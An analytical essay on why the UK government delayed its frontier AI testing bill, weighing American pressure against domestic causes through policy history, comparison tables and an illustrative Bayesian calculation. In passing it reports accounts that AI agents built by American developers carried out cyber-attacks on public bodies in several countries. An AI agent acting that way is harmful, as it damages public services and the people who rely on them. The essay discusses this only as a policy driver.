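On the day of Vance's speech, Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's closing declaration. Sixty countries signed it, including France, China and India, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The declaration called for AI to be open, inclusive and ethical, and listed sustainability as a priority. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found it unclear on global governance and weak on national security.

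There were grounds for suspecting that Britain refused to sign the summit declaration mainly to stay aligned with the United States. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* mentioned earlier reports that Britain would not sign after American officials raised concerns about the wording, which was said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI". Britain does not seem to have shared that concern, because it signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the same summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

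Others took the stated reason more seriously. The Law Gazette wrote that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", Britain because the text was too vague and the United States because it disliked regulation. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggested that the refusal could even be a defence of the safety agenda Britain had launched at Bletchley.

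Either way, Britain's refusal to sign the declaration is weak evidence about why the bill was delayed. The declaration imposed no legal duties, so Britain could have rejected it and still passed a testing law. If ministers thought the declaration was too weak on security, the bill was an obvious way to go further.

When Britain refused to sign the Paris AI communique, a Downing Street spokesman insisted "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). Two weeks later the Guardian attributed the bill's delay to a similar motive, and the government's reply contained no denial. That omission is a little more suspicious because the government had been willing to deny an American motive outright over Paris. But the Paris refusal was an international row in which Britain risked offending France, while few people outside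 Westminster were following the bill, so the press office had less need to deny anything.

### From safety to security

Three days after the summit, on 14 February, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The official reason, which Kyle (2025) gave in a letter to Chi Onwurah, was that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. At the same time, the UK government announced a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow.

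Britain dropped the word "safety" in the same week that Vance had disparaged it, which looks like a gesture to Washington. Kyle's speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, opens with innovation, ChatGPT and the pace of progress. That would have suited American listeners, though a technology minister might well open any speech on AI that way.

The institute's work seems to have changed less than its name. On 24 February, the day of the Guardian's story, Kyle told Parliament that AISI would take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He also cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The renaming did not change AISI's legal status. It might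 have made the bill easier to defend, because a Trump official would find it harder to object to tests for biological weapons than to something called AI safety. Kyle may have changed his language to suit Washington, but he could have done that and still introduced the bill.

### Mandelson's pitch for investment

Mandelson was ambassador from 10 February to 11 September 2025, according to the UK government's *The Rt Hon Lord Peter Mandelson*. The Guardian's story on the bill mentioned his proposals for making Britain the main hub for American AI investment. He had AI in mind from the start. In December 2024, Feryal Clark, the minister who had promised the frontier consultation, congratulated him on his appointment. According to the UK government's *WhatsApps between Peter Mandelson and Feryal Clark*, he replied with a British flag, a plus sign, an American flag and "= AI", and added that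 his "chief AI buddy" in America was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

Mandelson also had chances to discuss the bill with Kyle between 13 January, when the government was apparently still planning a spring consultation, and 11 February, when Vallance would no longer give a date. The UK government's list of the published papers includes a meeting between the two men on 29 January and emails between them on 8 February. These contacts don't show that they discussed the bill, and a new ambassador would have met the technology secretary in any case.

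In public, Mandelson supported some regulation. In July 2025 he said that Britain was benefiting from not being bound by EU rules but could still regulate technology in "a responsible, safe way", according to Bloomberg Government's *UK-US Tech Union Benefits From Brexit, British Ambassador Says* (2025). A law that imposed only a testing duty would be compatible with that position. But as ambassador he was promoting Britain to American companies on the basis of its light rules, so he had an obvious interest in the government not passing such a law.

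By then Mandelson was working on a wider agreement. In a letter to Starmer on 21 July, he said it was "vital" to use Trump's coming visit to Scotland to make progress on "our goal" of a technology partnership, and suggested complimenting Trump on getting his main tax and spending law through Congress. Cole (2026), who reported the letter in *Peter Mandelson advised UK PM to pile praise on Trump, emails show*, mentions no suggestion that Starmer should offer to drop the AI bill. On the same day, Vallance told peers that the government was preparing its consultation.

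The phrase "our goal" suggests that Britain wanted the partnership for its own sake. The New Statesman (2025) similarly described the technology deal that month as the one part of the trade talks that could advance Labour's own agenda and not just limit the damage from tariffs. Mandelson's work is therefore at least as strong evidence that the bill was delayed for the sake of investment as that it was delayed for fear of offending Trump.

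### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Trump and Starmer signed the Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers on 18 September 2025. Its stated purpose was to help the two countries work together on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. According to TechInformed, American companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI pledged £31 billion alongside the deal for AI infrastructure and related technology in Britain.

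The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* has one line that could bear on the bill, which says the two governments intend to work on "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the deal would advance "pro-innovation policies worldwide", according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025). Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought the agreement could shape how British law developed.

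That reading is possible, but the phrase is too vague to rule out a testing law. Matt Clifford had called Britain's approach "pro-innovation" in the same plan that urged ministers to clarify the rules for frontier models quickly. The memorandum is not legally binding and does not mention frontier legislation. Under it, AISI and CAISI are to improve their understanding of what the most advanced models can do. So the Trump administration endorsed in writing the kind of work Kyle's bill was meant to support. If Washington objected to the bill, it probably objected to making companies take part.

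The deal came seven months after the Guardian's story, so it cannot have caused the first delay, but it may have contributed to the later one. It would take effect alongside "substantive progress" on the two countries' broader trade agreement, so any quarrel over trade could put it at risk. From September, ministers therefore had a new reason not to publish a consultation that might annoy American companies or officials. But before the deal was signed, ministers had already become vague about the bill, and Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle, its main advocate.

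### How different would the bill have been from EU law?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers far more than the frontier AI bill would have. It bans some uses of AI and regulates others it classes as high-risk, such as software for choosing job applicants. Since August 2025 it has also required most developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

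The Act adds duties for the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

British ministers wanted a much smaller law than the EU's AI Act. Starmer had urged Britain to go its own way on AI regulation, according to an AFP report in The Standard. Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* contrasted the Act's broad scope with Labour's focus on the most powerful models. As Kyle described it, his two-part bill had no list of banned or high-risk uses and no copyright duties.

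The UK bill would have been stricter than EU rules in one respect, because Kyle wanted companies to let a government institute, AISI, test their models before release. The EU leaves developers to evaluate their own models before release, although the Commission can demand access and run its own tests. A company that sold its models in both markets would have had to do most of the evaluation work to comply with EU rules anyway, so the extra burden in Britain would have come mainly from giving AISI access and waiting for its results.

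Wanting to differ from Brussels therefore gave ministers good reason to keep the bill narrow, but little reason to delay it. IAPP noted that Labour had avoided copying the EU's Act while repeatedly promising an AI law of its own. Ministers held both positions in the summer of 2024, when they planned to have the bill ready by the end of the year, so their dislike of the EU's approach can't explain what changed in early 2025. The government wasn't turning away from Europe in general at that time either. The BBC described it as trying to stay on good terms with Trump while building closer ties with the EU, and Vallance told MPs that he wanted rules Britain could share with both the US and the EU.

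By then, looking European had become riskier for Britain. Lord Strasburger had raised that worry with Kyle on the day of the American election. Three months later the American vice-president attacked European regulation in person, and any British law aimed at American developers, however short, risked the same criticism. If ministers delayed the bill for that reason, they were keeping their distance from Brussels because of Washington.

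The delay would have a separate European explanation if ministers had a motive unrelated to Trump, such as wanting to see how the EU's new rules worked before writing their own. They don't seem to have given this reason, although it would have been an easy and respectable one to give. In early 2025 the EU was still drafting the code of practice that tells developers how to comply, and RUSI thought the first drafts promising, so waiting for the final version would have been sensible.

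### What annoyed Washington in December 2025

In December 2025 the United States stopped implementing the technology deal. This is a rough test of the idea that Britain was accommodating Washington, because American officials were now openly pressing Britain and had good reason to list their complaints.

The Americans were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and restrictions on food imports, according to a New York Times report cited in Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). AI safety law was not among these grievances. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reported that, according to British officials, the Americans had been seeking trade concessions outside the technology partnership.

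The table shows how far Britain had moved on each one. Its sources are Free Malaysia Today, City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*, and a Guardian report that Sylhet Mirror reposted as *US puts £31bn tech 'prosperity deal' with Britain on ice*.

| American grievance | What Britain had offered or considered | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services tax | Proposals in the spring to reduce what American companies paid | Unchanged in the Budget |
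| Online safety rules | A promise to review how they were enforced | Still in force |
| Food standards | Lower tariffs on beef and some other American farm products | Standards unchanged |

If Washington had been pressing Britain hard over AI safety law, the subject would probably have come up in this dispute. Its absence counts against the idea that the Americans had demanded the delay, but it is much weaker evidence against the idea that Britain delayed the bill to avoid American objections. By December Britain had published no bill and no consultation, and ministers would not give a date for either, so American negotiators had nothing to complain about. Their silence could mean that they had never cared about the bill, or that Britain had held it back before they needed to ask.

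The rules that Britain kept are more revealing, because they show that the government did not drop every policy Washington disliked. Ministers insisted that they would not negotiate away digital regulation or the tax, even with a US$40 billion deal at stake. In February 2026, two months after the pause, Starmer announced that he would bring all chatbots under the online safety law, according to the International Bar Association.

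But the frontier AI bill was easier to give up than any of these. The tax raised money, and the online safety rules were already law. Weakening either would have required a public decision that MPs could attack, whereas ministers could hold back an unpublished bill by doing nothing. British officials sometimes tried to calm American fears in advance. Days before Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026, diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). The same caution a year earlier could have kept the bill unpublished without leaving any public trace.

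Even so, fear of Washington would explain the delay only if ministers also cared less about the bill than about the rules they defended. The Guardian report on the pause noted that the government had stood by its manifesto promise on farming standards. The same manifesto also promised binding rules for frontier AI companies.

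## How has the claim fared since mid-2025?

The broadest version of the claim, that Britain would not regulate American AI developers while Trump was in office, has looked weaker since October 2026, when the government proposed powers to regulate them. The narrower version, that ministers held the bill back in early 2025 because they expected American objections, is harder to test against that proposal. By autumn 2026 Britain had a new prime minister and the public was much more worried about AI, so ministers faced a different decision.

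### How the argument moved on

Suspicion of an American connection persisted in Parliament. The rumours that Lord Rook put to Narayan in February 2026 were about a technology deal Britain hoped to get from Washington, whereas the Guardian's story was about a bill that ministers were holding back.

By autumn 2026 critics had begun asking why Andy Burnham's government would not promise a law either. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found ministers struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks to address. She described legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm AI was already doing, such as its effects on mental health.

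That explanation does not depend on Trump, and it fits how ministers kept changing the bill's subject during 2025. But concern about the US reaction could itself have caused the disagreement about the bill's purpose, if some ministers wanted a vaguer or later law to avoid annoying anyone in Washington.

The government's critics also disagreed with each other. On 1 December, Khan (2026) complained in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that Labour was "still refusing to commit to new laws". Five weeks earlier, Smith had complained that the government was taking sweeping powers over AI companies with almost no debate. Both had a point, because ministers were refusing to promise an AI bill while adding an AI clause to a bill on another subject.

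### A new session and an abandoned plan

Kyle's "comprehensive" bill, covering both safety and copyright, was meant for the session of Parliament that began in May 2026. The government first had to deal with another unfinished technology bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It carried that bill over from the previous session and reintroduced it in the Commons on 14 May, and the bill had reached the Lords by 17 June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

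A crowded timetable may have kept the frontier AI bill out of the 2024–26 session. It is a weaker excuse for leaving the bill out of the next session, because ministers had a new legislative programme to fill and had had almost two years to bid for a slot.

Starmer's ministers had not entirely given up on compulsory testing. On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that they had begun work on requiring companies to submit models for testing before release, the main duty in Kyle's original bill, but that the work lapsed in Starmer's last months as prime minister.

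If the report is right, ministers returned to the idea while Trump was president, so fear of him did not stop them working on it. But this is a limited test of the claim, because private work would not have provoked Washington until ministers published something, and they never did.

The timing of the plan's collapse suggests a domestic cause. Trump was president both when the work began and when it stopped, so his presidency alone can't explain the change. A departing prime minister has trouble getting departments to agree on a new law, and officials have little reason to hurry with a plan that his successor may drop.

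The report is also relevant to the dispute over whether a finished bill existed in February 2025. Officials with a complete text would have had less need to begin work again a year or so later, which slightly favours Vallance's statement that there was "no Bill". However, "begun work" is a loose phrase, and ministers may have wanted a different version of the duty.

### What happened when DSIT closed

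Burnham took office in the summer of 2026, abolished DSIT and gave Narayan a seat in the cabinet. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) presented the promotion as a sign that Britain took AI seriously. But according to Khan, Burnham had said he had to be persuaded to have a cabinet minister for AI.

After the change, several parts of the government shared responsibility for AI policy. Narayan made his main policy statement of the autumn from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments. The Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade jointly published the speech he gave the same day. A third department, for digital policy, culture, media and sport, was helping to plan the response to accidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Lord Vallance chaired an AI taskforce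 that reported to the prime minister. At the end of November Burnham added a cabinet committee on AI, which he chaired.

DSIT was clearly responsible for a frontier AI bill but failed to produce one in two years. Its abolition is a plausible domestic reason for further delay after the summer of 2026, but it can't explain the earlier delay. It may even help a future bill, because the prime minister is now directly in charge of the subject.

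British diplomats were also trying to reassure Trump officials about the new Burnham government's technology policy. That would have made it awkward to announce a frontier AI bill early, even if nobody had mentioned the bill.

### Why Narayan would not promise a bill

Pressure for a law grew quickly in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of failing to "act responsibly". According to Breese, there were also growing reports that AI agents built by American developers had carried out cyber-attacks on public bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

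Narayan responded by calling for stronger British defences. Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, reported that Narayan wanted Britain to take a lead in dealing with the technology's threats. At Labour's conference that month, Narayan claimed that Britain had already, in effect, banned superintelligence.

According to Breese, he said that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model with the transformer architecture, the design behind most chatbots. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

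John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer may train a model in Britain on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses anything else, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Buyers thought Narayan was really describing how hard and expensive it is to license enough text and images.

Gregor Schmid, a partner at Taylor Wessing, pointed to the closest thing to a British test case, Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI. The photo agency alleged, among other things, that Stability had copied its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped that part of the claim after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain.

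The case shows the main weakness in Narayan's argument. Copyright law may discourage companies from training models in Britain, but they can train them in America and then offer them to British users. Kyle designed his bill for those models. Neither of Narayan's reasons addresses them, since a shortage of British data centres does not protect British users from a model built in California.

Narayan was answering calls to ban superintelligence, so he may not have had Kyle's bill in mind. But he did not say that the government still planned to make testing compulsory. An argument about British copyright would also have helped him avoid discussing American reactions, if he had wanted to. That is a reason to treat his explanation with some caution, but it is not evidence that he was hiding anything.

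Narayan gave a better argument in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. He said Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories early in the Industrial Revolution, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors. He concluded that protecting people takes "more than simply passing new laws" and requires expert institutions.

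AISI, with more than 100 technical specialists, is a good example of such an institution. But the comparison with the 1833 inspectors also supports the case for Kyle's bill. An act of Parliament let them enter a mill without its owner's consent, and AISI has no such act behind it.

Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that "We will legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Companies had already promised much the same in Seoul, and Kyle's bill was meant to make such promises binding.

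### The clause in the cyber bill

The government soon saw a reason to legislate. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. MPs and peers had been trying for months to add AI to the bill.

By early June the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed a new clause, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), covering emergencies in which an AI system used by a data centre causes or contributes to a security or operational failure. *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reported that parliamentarians complained in a debate on 14 July that the cyber bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it".

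On 12 October ministers said they were considering how to fill the gap. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the bill might help Britain understand and guard against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". He gave the example of reporting near misses, incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not. He promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the organisations that would have to carry them out.

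The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. Smith describes much wider powers, with ministers having very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make developers run their own tests and punish those that refused.

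Both descriptions could be accurate, because a clause can give ministers wide powers even if they intend to use them only to investigate accidents. According to Telecompaper, ministers will follow the amendment with secondary legislation (detailed rules made under powers in an act) and will consult the industry. The clause's requirements for an American developer would therefore depend largely on rules that did not yet exist when the government tabled it.

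Smith explains that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model and its developer could count as a critical supplier to an essential service under this clause of the bill. The same could apply when the service has built its own system on an open-weight model. This differs from Kyle's plan, as the table shows.

| | Kyle's frontier AI bill, as he described it in 2024 | The October 2026 clause, as Smith and Telecompaper describe it |
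|---|---|---|
| Which companies | The few that build the most powerful models | Developers whose models essential services depend on, wherever they are based |
| What brings a model under the law | Its planned release | Its use by an essential service |
| Main duty | Let AISI test the model | Accept inspections and tests, and carry out tests if told to |
| Penalty for refusing | None that Kyle described | Sanctions |
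| Details | Left to a consultation before the bill | Left to secondary legislation and a consultation after it |

For a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the clause could be the tougher of the two, because it comes with penalties and ministers could decide later how much to demand. But it would probably be worse at catching a dangerous model before the public could use it. If the law applies only once an essential service depends on a model, the company may have released the model long before then.

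The clause also weakens the argument that the frontier AI bill was too complicated to introduce. In October 2026 ministers took a power first and left many of the hard details until later. They could have tried that in 2025, though peers would probably have attacked it. The clause also had the advantage of being in a bill that was already most of the way through Parliament.

Smith objected to the lack of scrutiny. The government had tabled the clause at the last stage when the Lords could make substantial changes, and she expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it.

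The bill was back in the Commons by 24 November, when MPs voted on a motion to reject Lords Amendment 108, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). On 30 November the bill had still not passed, and the government was planning another amendment, in which it would promise to review whether the new rules should cover its own services.

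The clause did not satisfy the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. When it reported on 18 November, the committee still counted the lack of a legal right of access to models as a gap.

### Testing with Washington's help

In his statement of 12 October, Narayan also told MPs that over the previous few weeks ministers had been "working closely with the labs and the US government" so that AISI would "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The talks took place at the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Narayan confirmed that AISI was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

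The word "retain" suggests that Britain had been at risk of losing its access, perhaps because of the American export controls that had led Anthropic to withdraw models. So by autumn 2026, AISI seems to have needed the American government's goodwill as well as the companies'.

This gave ministers a more concrete reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington than anything the Guardian's sources had mentioned in February 2025. It also reduced what a British law could achieve, because Parliament can order a company to submit its model to AISI but can't exempt the company from American export controls.

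Other parts of the British government had come to rely on frontier models too. In two pilot programmes, officials had used them to find and deal with 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of the work. Smith wrote more generally that Britain depends on American and Chinese models.

Ministers tabled the clause seven days after Narayan's statement, even though they had just been negotiating with Washington over access. They may have thought American officials would not mind a measure about hospitals and power stations, or they may have raised it with those officials beforehand. Narayan did not link the talks to the bill in the statement.

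### Burnham's international plan

Burnham set out his own position to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees, on 30 November 2026. The Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered a cyber-attack, and he said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He told the MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could start to do significant harm, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026).

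His remedy was an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four principles for it:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
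- AI does good, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Two of these principles, on incident reports and independent checks, would make sensible duties in a British law, but Burnham did not propose legislation. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models. He had already spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

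There is a reasonable case for working through the G20. Narayan argued in his October speech that no country can isolate itself when anyone can download increasingly capable models, and a British testing duty would do little about a model a Chinese company had put online. In February 2025, Vallance had made a similar argument for international rules.

But the plan also gives Washington considerable influence. The United States belongs to the G20, which works by consensus, so the Trump administration could weaken or block the compact. Burnham has said that common international principles should come first. If ministers wait for these before writing a British law, American policy will affect the timetable in a way that can be established without anonymous sources.

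It would also mean a long wait, since Burnham is to host the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, more than three years after the King's Speech that first mentioned the legislation. Barker added that, judging by Burnham's first four months in office, his timeline could change dramatically.

### Does the clause count against the claim?

A government unwilling to regulate American developers under Trump would not have tabled the October clause. Ministers are also not trying to avoid every other argument with American technology companies. In his speech, Narayan boasted of banning the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, announcing a social media ban for under-16s, and standing up to "the richest man in the world", presumably Elon Musk.

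Those who think Britain delayed the bill to accommodate the Trump administration can reply that the pressure on ministers had eased since early 2025. The attacks by AI agents gave Britain a reason to act that Washington could hardly dismiss, since American government websites were among the targets. OpenAI and Anthropic were urging British lawmakers to regulate, and the United States had stopped implementing its technology deal with Britain.

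All of this is plausible, but if the missing bill is evidence of American pressure and a new clause is evidence that the pressure had eased, nothing ministers do could count against the claim. Anyone making this argument should be able to point to a sign that ministers felt less constrained by Washington in October 2026 than before. Narayan's statement suggests the opposite, if anything, because Britain was then asking the American government to help AISI keep its access.

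The form of the clause does not settle the question either. Ministers put it into a bill about essential services, presented it as a cyber-security measure and left the details for later. A government might do this to regulate American companies without provoking Trump, but one short of parliamentary time would have done the same, because the cyber bill was the quickest way to pass the clause.

The clause is also poor evidence about the original decision because different people were in office by the time it was tabled. Starmer was no longer prime minister, Kyle had left the technology brief a year earlier, and Mandelson was no longer ambassador. The government that tabled the clause could have been bolder than the one that held the bill back twenty months earlier, in February 2025.

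It is harder to blame Trump for the delay to the other half of Kyle's bill, the plan to make AISI an arm's-length body. That change would have put no duty on any American company, and the US government had agreed in the 2025 technology deal that AISI should work with its American counterpart. Ministers could have introduced the measure alone, as a very short bill, but had not done so by December 2026. They may have thought that this would only draw attention to the missing half. It is at least as likely that, once Kyle had gone, no minister cared enough about the plan to spend parliamentary time on it.

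## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

The best evidence would be government papers from November 2024 to February 2025, because they would show whether the consultation was ready and who decided to hold it back. No such papers are known to be public. The public evidence mostly fits several explanations, so whether readers believe the bill was delayed to accommodate the Trump administration depends heavily on how likely they thought that was beforehand.

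### What it means to say that Trump caused the delay

The claim that ministers delayed the bill because of Trump is too vague to test. A testable version is whether the government would have introduced the bill by the time Parliament rose for the summer in July 2025 if Trump had lost the election. His victory could then have been any of the following:

- A sole cause: the bill was otherwise ready, and nothing else held it up.
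- A necessary cause: other problems played a part, but ministers would have introduced the bill by July if he had lost.
- A contributing cause: his victory made the delay longer or more likely, but the bill would have missed July anyway.
- A pretext: his victory made no difference, and people in government used it to explain a delay that had another cause.

The date used to judge whether the bill was delayed matters a great deal. In January 2025 ministers apparently planned to consult in the spring, which left little chance of a bill by July. If the election didn't affect that timing, the bill would probably have missed July even if Trump had lost. The government might still have published a consultation if he had lost, which it failed to do after he won.

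Whether Washington demanded the delay or ministers only expected it to object is a separate question, since either could have been a necessary cause or a minor one. A demand involves at least two people in two governments, and someone usually writes it down. Accommodating an expected objection is much harder to prove, and also harder to disprove, because it might leave only one sentence in a note to a minister, or nothing at all if the minister had the thought alone.

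### How process tracing works

Nobody can observe what would have happened to the bill under a different American president. Historians and political scientists have the same problem with any single event, and one method they use is process tracing. They work out what the record should contain if each explanation were true, such as a certain order of events or certain wording in drafts, and then look for it. Some kinds of evidence prove much more than others.

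An explanation that fails a "hoop test" can be ruled out, but passing does not prove it, because rival explanations may pass too. The simplest hoop test is that a cause must come before its effect. The copyright dispute of May 2025 came too late to explain the delay that the Guardian reported in February. The Washington explanation passes, because Trump had won the election and taken office before ministers stopped giving a spring date. Any other explanation in which ministers had second thoughts that winter also passes.

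"Smoking gun" evidence strongly supports an explanation, but failing to find it weakens the explanation only a little. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, compares it to finding a murder suspect holding a recently fired gun. For anticipatory accommodation, the smoking gun would be a note advising Kyle to hold back the consultation because the White House would object.

Weak hints, known as "straws in the wind", make an explanation slightly more or less likely. For example, when an MP asked Lord Vallance about Trump, he replied that there was "no Bill at the moment".

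A single piece of evidence can confirm one explanation and rule out the others, but BetterEvaluation warns that such evidence is rarely available. Here it might be a message from Downing Street in late January 2025 saying that the consultation paper was ready to publish but had to wait because of Washington. That would establish the motive and show that the paper was not simply unfinished.

Gaps in the record weaken even the strict tests. The lack of any recorded objection from a company is only weak evidence against the lobbying explanation, though it would rule that explanation out if the records were complete. The published lists of ministers' meetings give too little detail. For example, DSIT (2025) gave the purpose of Kyle's meeting with Uber on 7 October 2024 as "To discuss AI adoption and diffusion", which is too vague to show whether the bill came up.

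The explanations can also be true together. A note showing that the Treasury worried about investment would support the growth explanation without weakening the Washington one.

### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what one would expect to find if each explanation were the main reason for the delay.

| Explanation | Timing | Documents | Scope of the bill | Conduct on other digital rules |
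|---|---|---|---|---|
| American demand | Plans change soon after contact with American officials | A telegram or meeting note recording the demand | Ministers drop or weaken the duty on companies | Britain gives way where Washington presses |
| Anticipatory accommodation | Plans change after Trump's victory or his first acts in office | Advice warning of an American reaction, but no American complaint | Ministers drop the duty on companies but could still give AISI its new status | Britain avoids new quarrels but may keep old rules |
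| Unready bill | Dates slip before November 2024 as well as after | Unfinished drafts and arguments over what the duties mean | The scope keeps changing | No particular pattern |
| Crowded timetable | The bill slips but the consultation goes ahead | A failed bid for a slot in the legislative programme | Ministers keep the bill short | Other bills are late too |
| Growth policy | Hesitation from July 2024, whoever is president | Treasury objections about investment | Lighter duties for every company, British or foreign | Softer rules for technology companies in general |
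| Company lobbying | Plans change after companies complain | Letters or meeting notes containing the complaints | Changes match what companies asked for | Concessions on whatever the companies mind most |
| Wish to differ from the EU | Caution from the start, or a pause until the EU's rules settle | Advice comparing the bill with the EU's AI Act | A narrow bill with no list of high-risk uses | Britain departs from EU rules elsewhere |

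The explanations differ most clearly in the documents each should have produced, but the government has not released those documents. The other columns overlap a good deal, but they still help somewhat in telling the explanations apart. For example, the missing consultation is strong evidence against the explanation that the timetable was too crowded.

GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reported that the government pulled the AI bill from the King's Speech of July 2024 at the last minute, for undisclosed reasons. If that is right, ministers had already held the bill back once while Joe Biden was president, which favours the domestic explanations.

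Britain's refusal to give up its technology tax and online safety law already counted against a general surrender to Washington on digital rules. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) gives a later example. After Britain announced a ban on social media for under-16s in June 2026, the US Embassy warned that the rules would burden American companies, but ministers did not drop the ban. However, this was sixteen months after the Guardian's story, and children's safety is a much more popular cause than testing frontier models.

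A change in American policy in the same month offers a further test. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, telling the Lords that the Trump administration had that week issued an executive order compelling developers to submit new frontier models for review. A British testing duty would no longer have looked strange beside American rules, so if fear of Washington had been the main obstacle, ministers should have found the bill easier to introduce from then on.

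Ministers did not introduce the bill. Starmer's government had been working on compulsory testing, but the work lapsed in his last months in office, and Burnham's government would not promise a bill. This counts somewhat against the Washington explanation for the second half of 2026. It is a weak test, because the government was changing hands and because American officials might accept their own government's review of American models but still resent a foreign one. It also has little bearing on what ministers feared in February 2025.

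### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It uses odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 40% means odds of 40 to 60, or about 0.67. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which makes the claim more likely if it is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

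This example starts with a 40% chance that Trump's victory was a necessary cause of the delay. Every figure in the example is illustrative.

Suppose a report like the Guardian's had a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 25% chance if it is false. Its appearance would then multiply the odds that the claim is true by 0.6 ÷ 0.25, or 2.4. That would raise the odds from 0.67 to 1.6, a probability of about 62%.

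Ministers' failure to answer questions about Trump has a much smaller ratio, 0.8 ÷ 0.7. Hansard records that when peers asked about the AI bill in November 2025, the minister replied that the government "do not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions". Ministers following that convention would decline to answer whatever the reason for the delay.

In October 2026, the government tabled a clause on AI companies while Trump was still in office. It would have been a little less likely to do so if it had earlier shelved the bill for fear of him (an estimated probability of 0.3) than if it had not (0.4).

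| Evidence added | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 40% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | 20% |
| The Guardian's report | 2.4 | 62% | 38% |
| Ministers' non-answers | 1.14 | 65% | 41% |
| The October 2026 clause | 0.75 | 58% | 34% |

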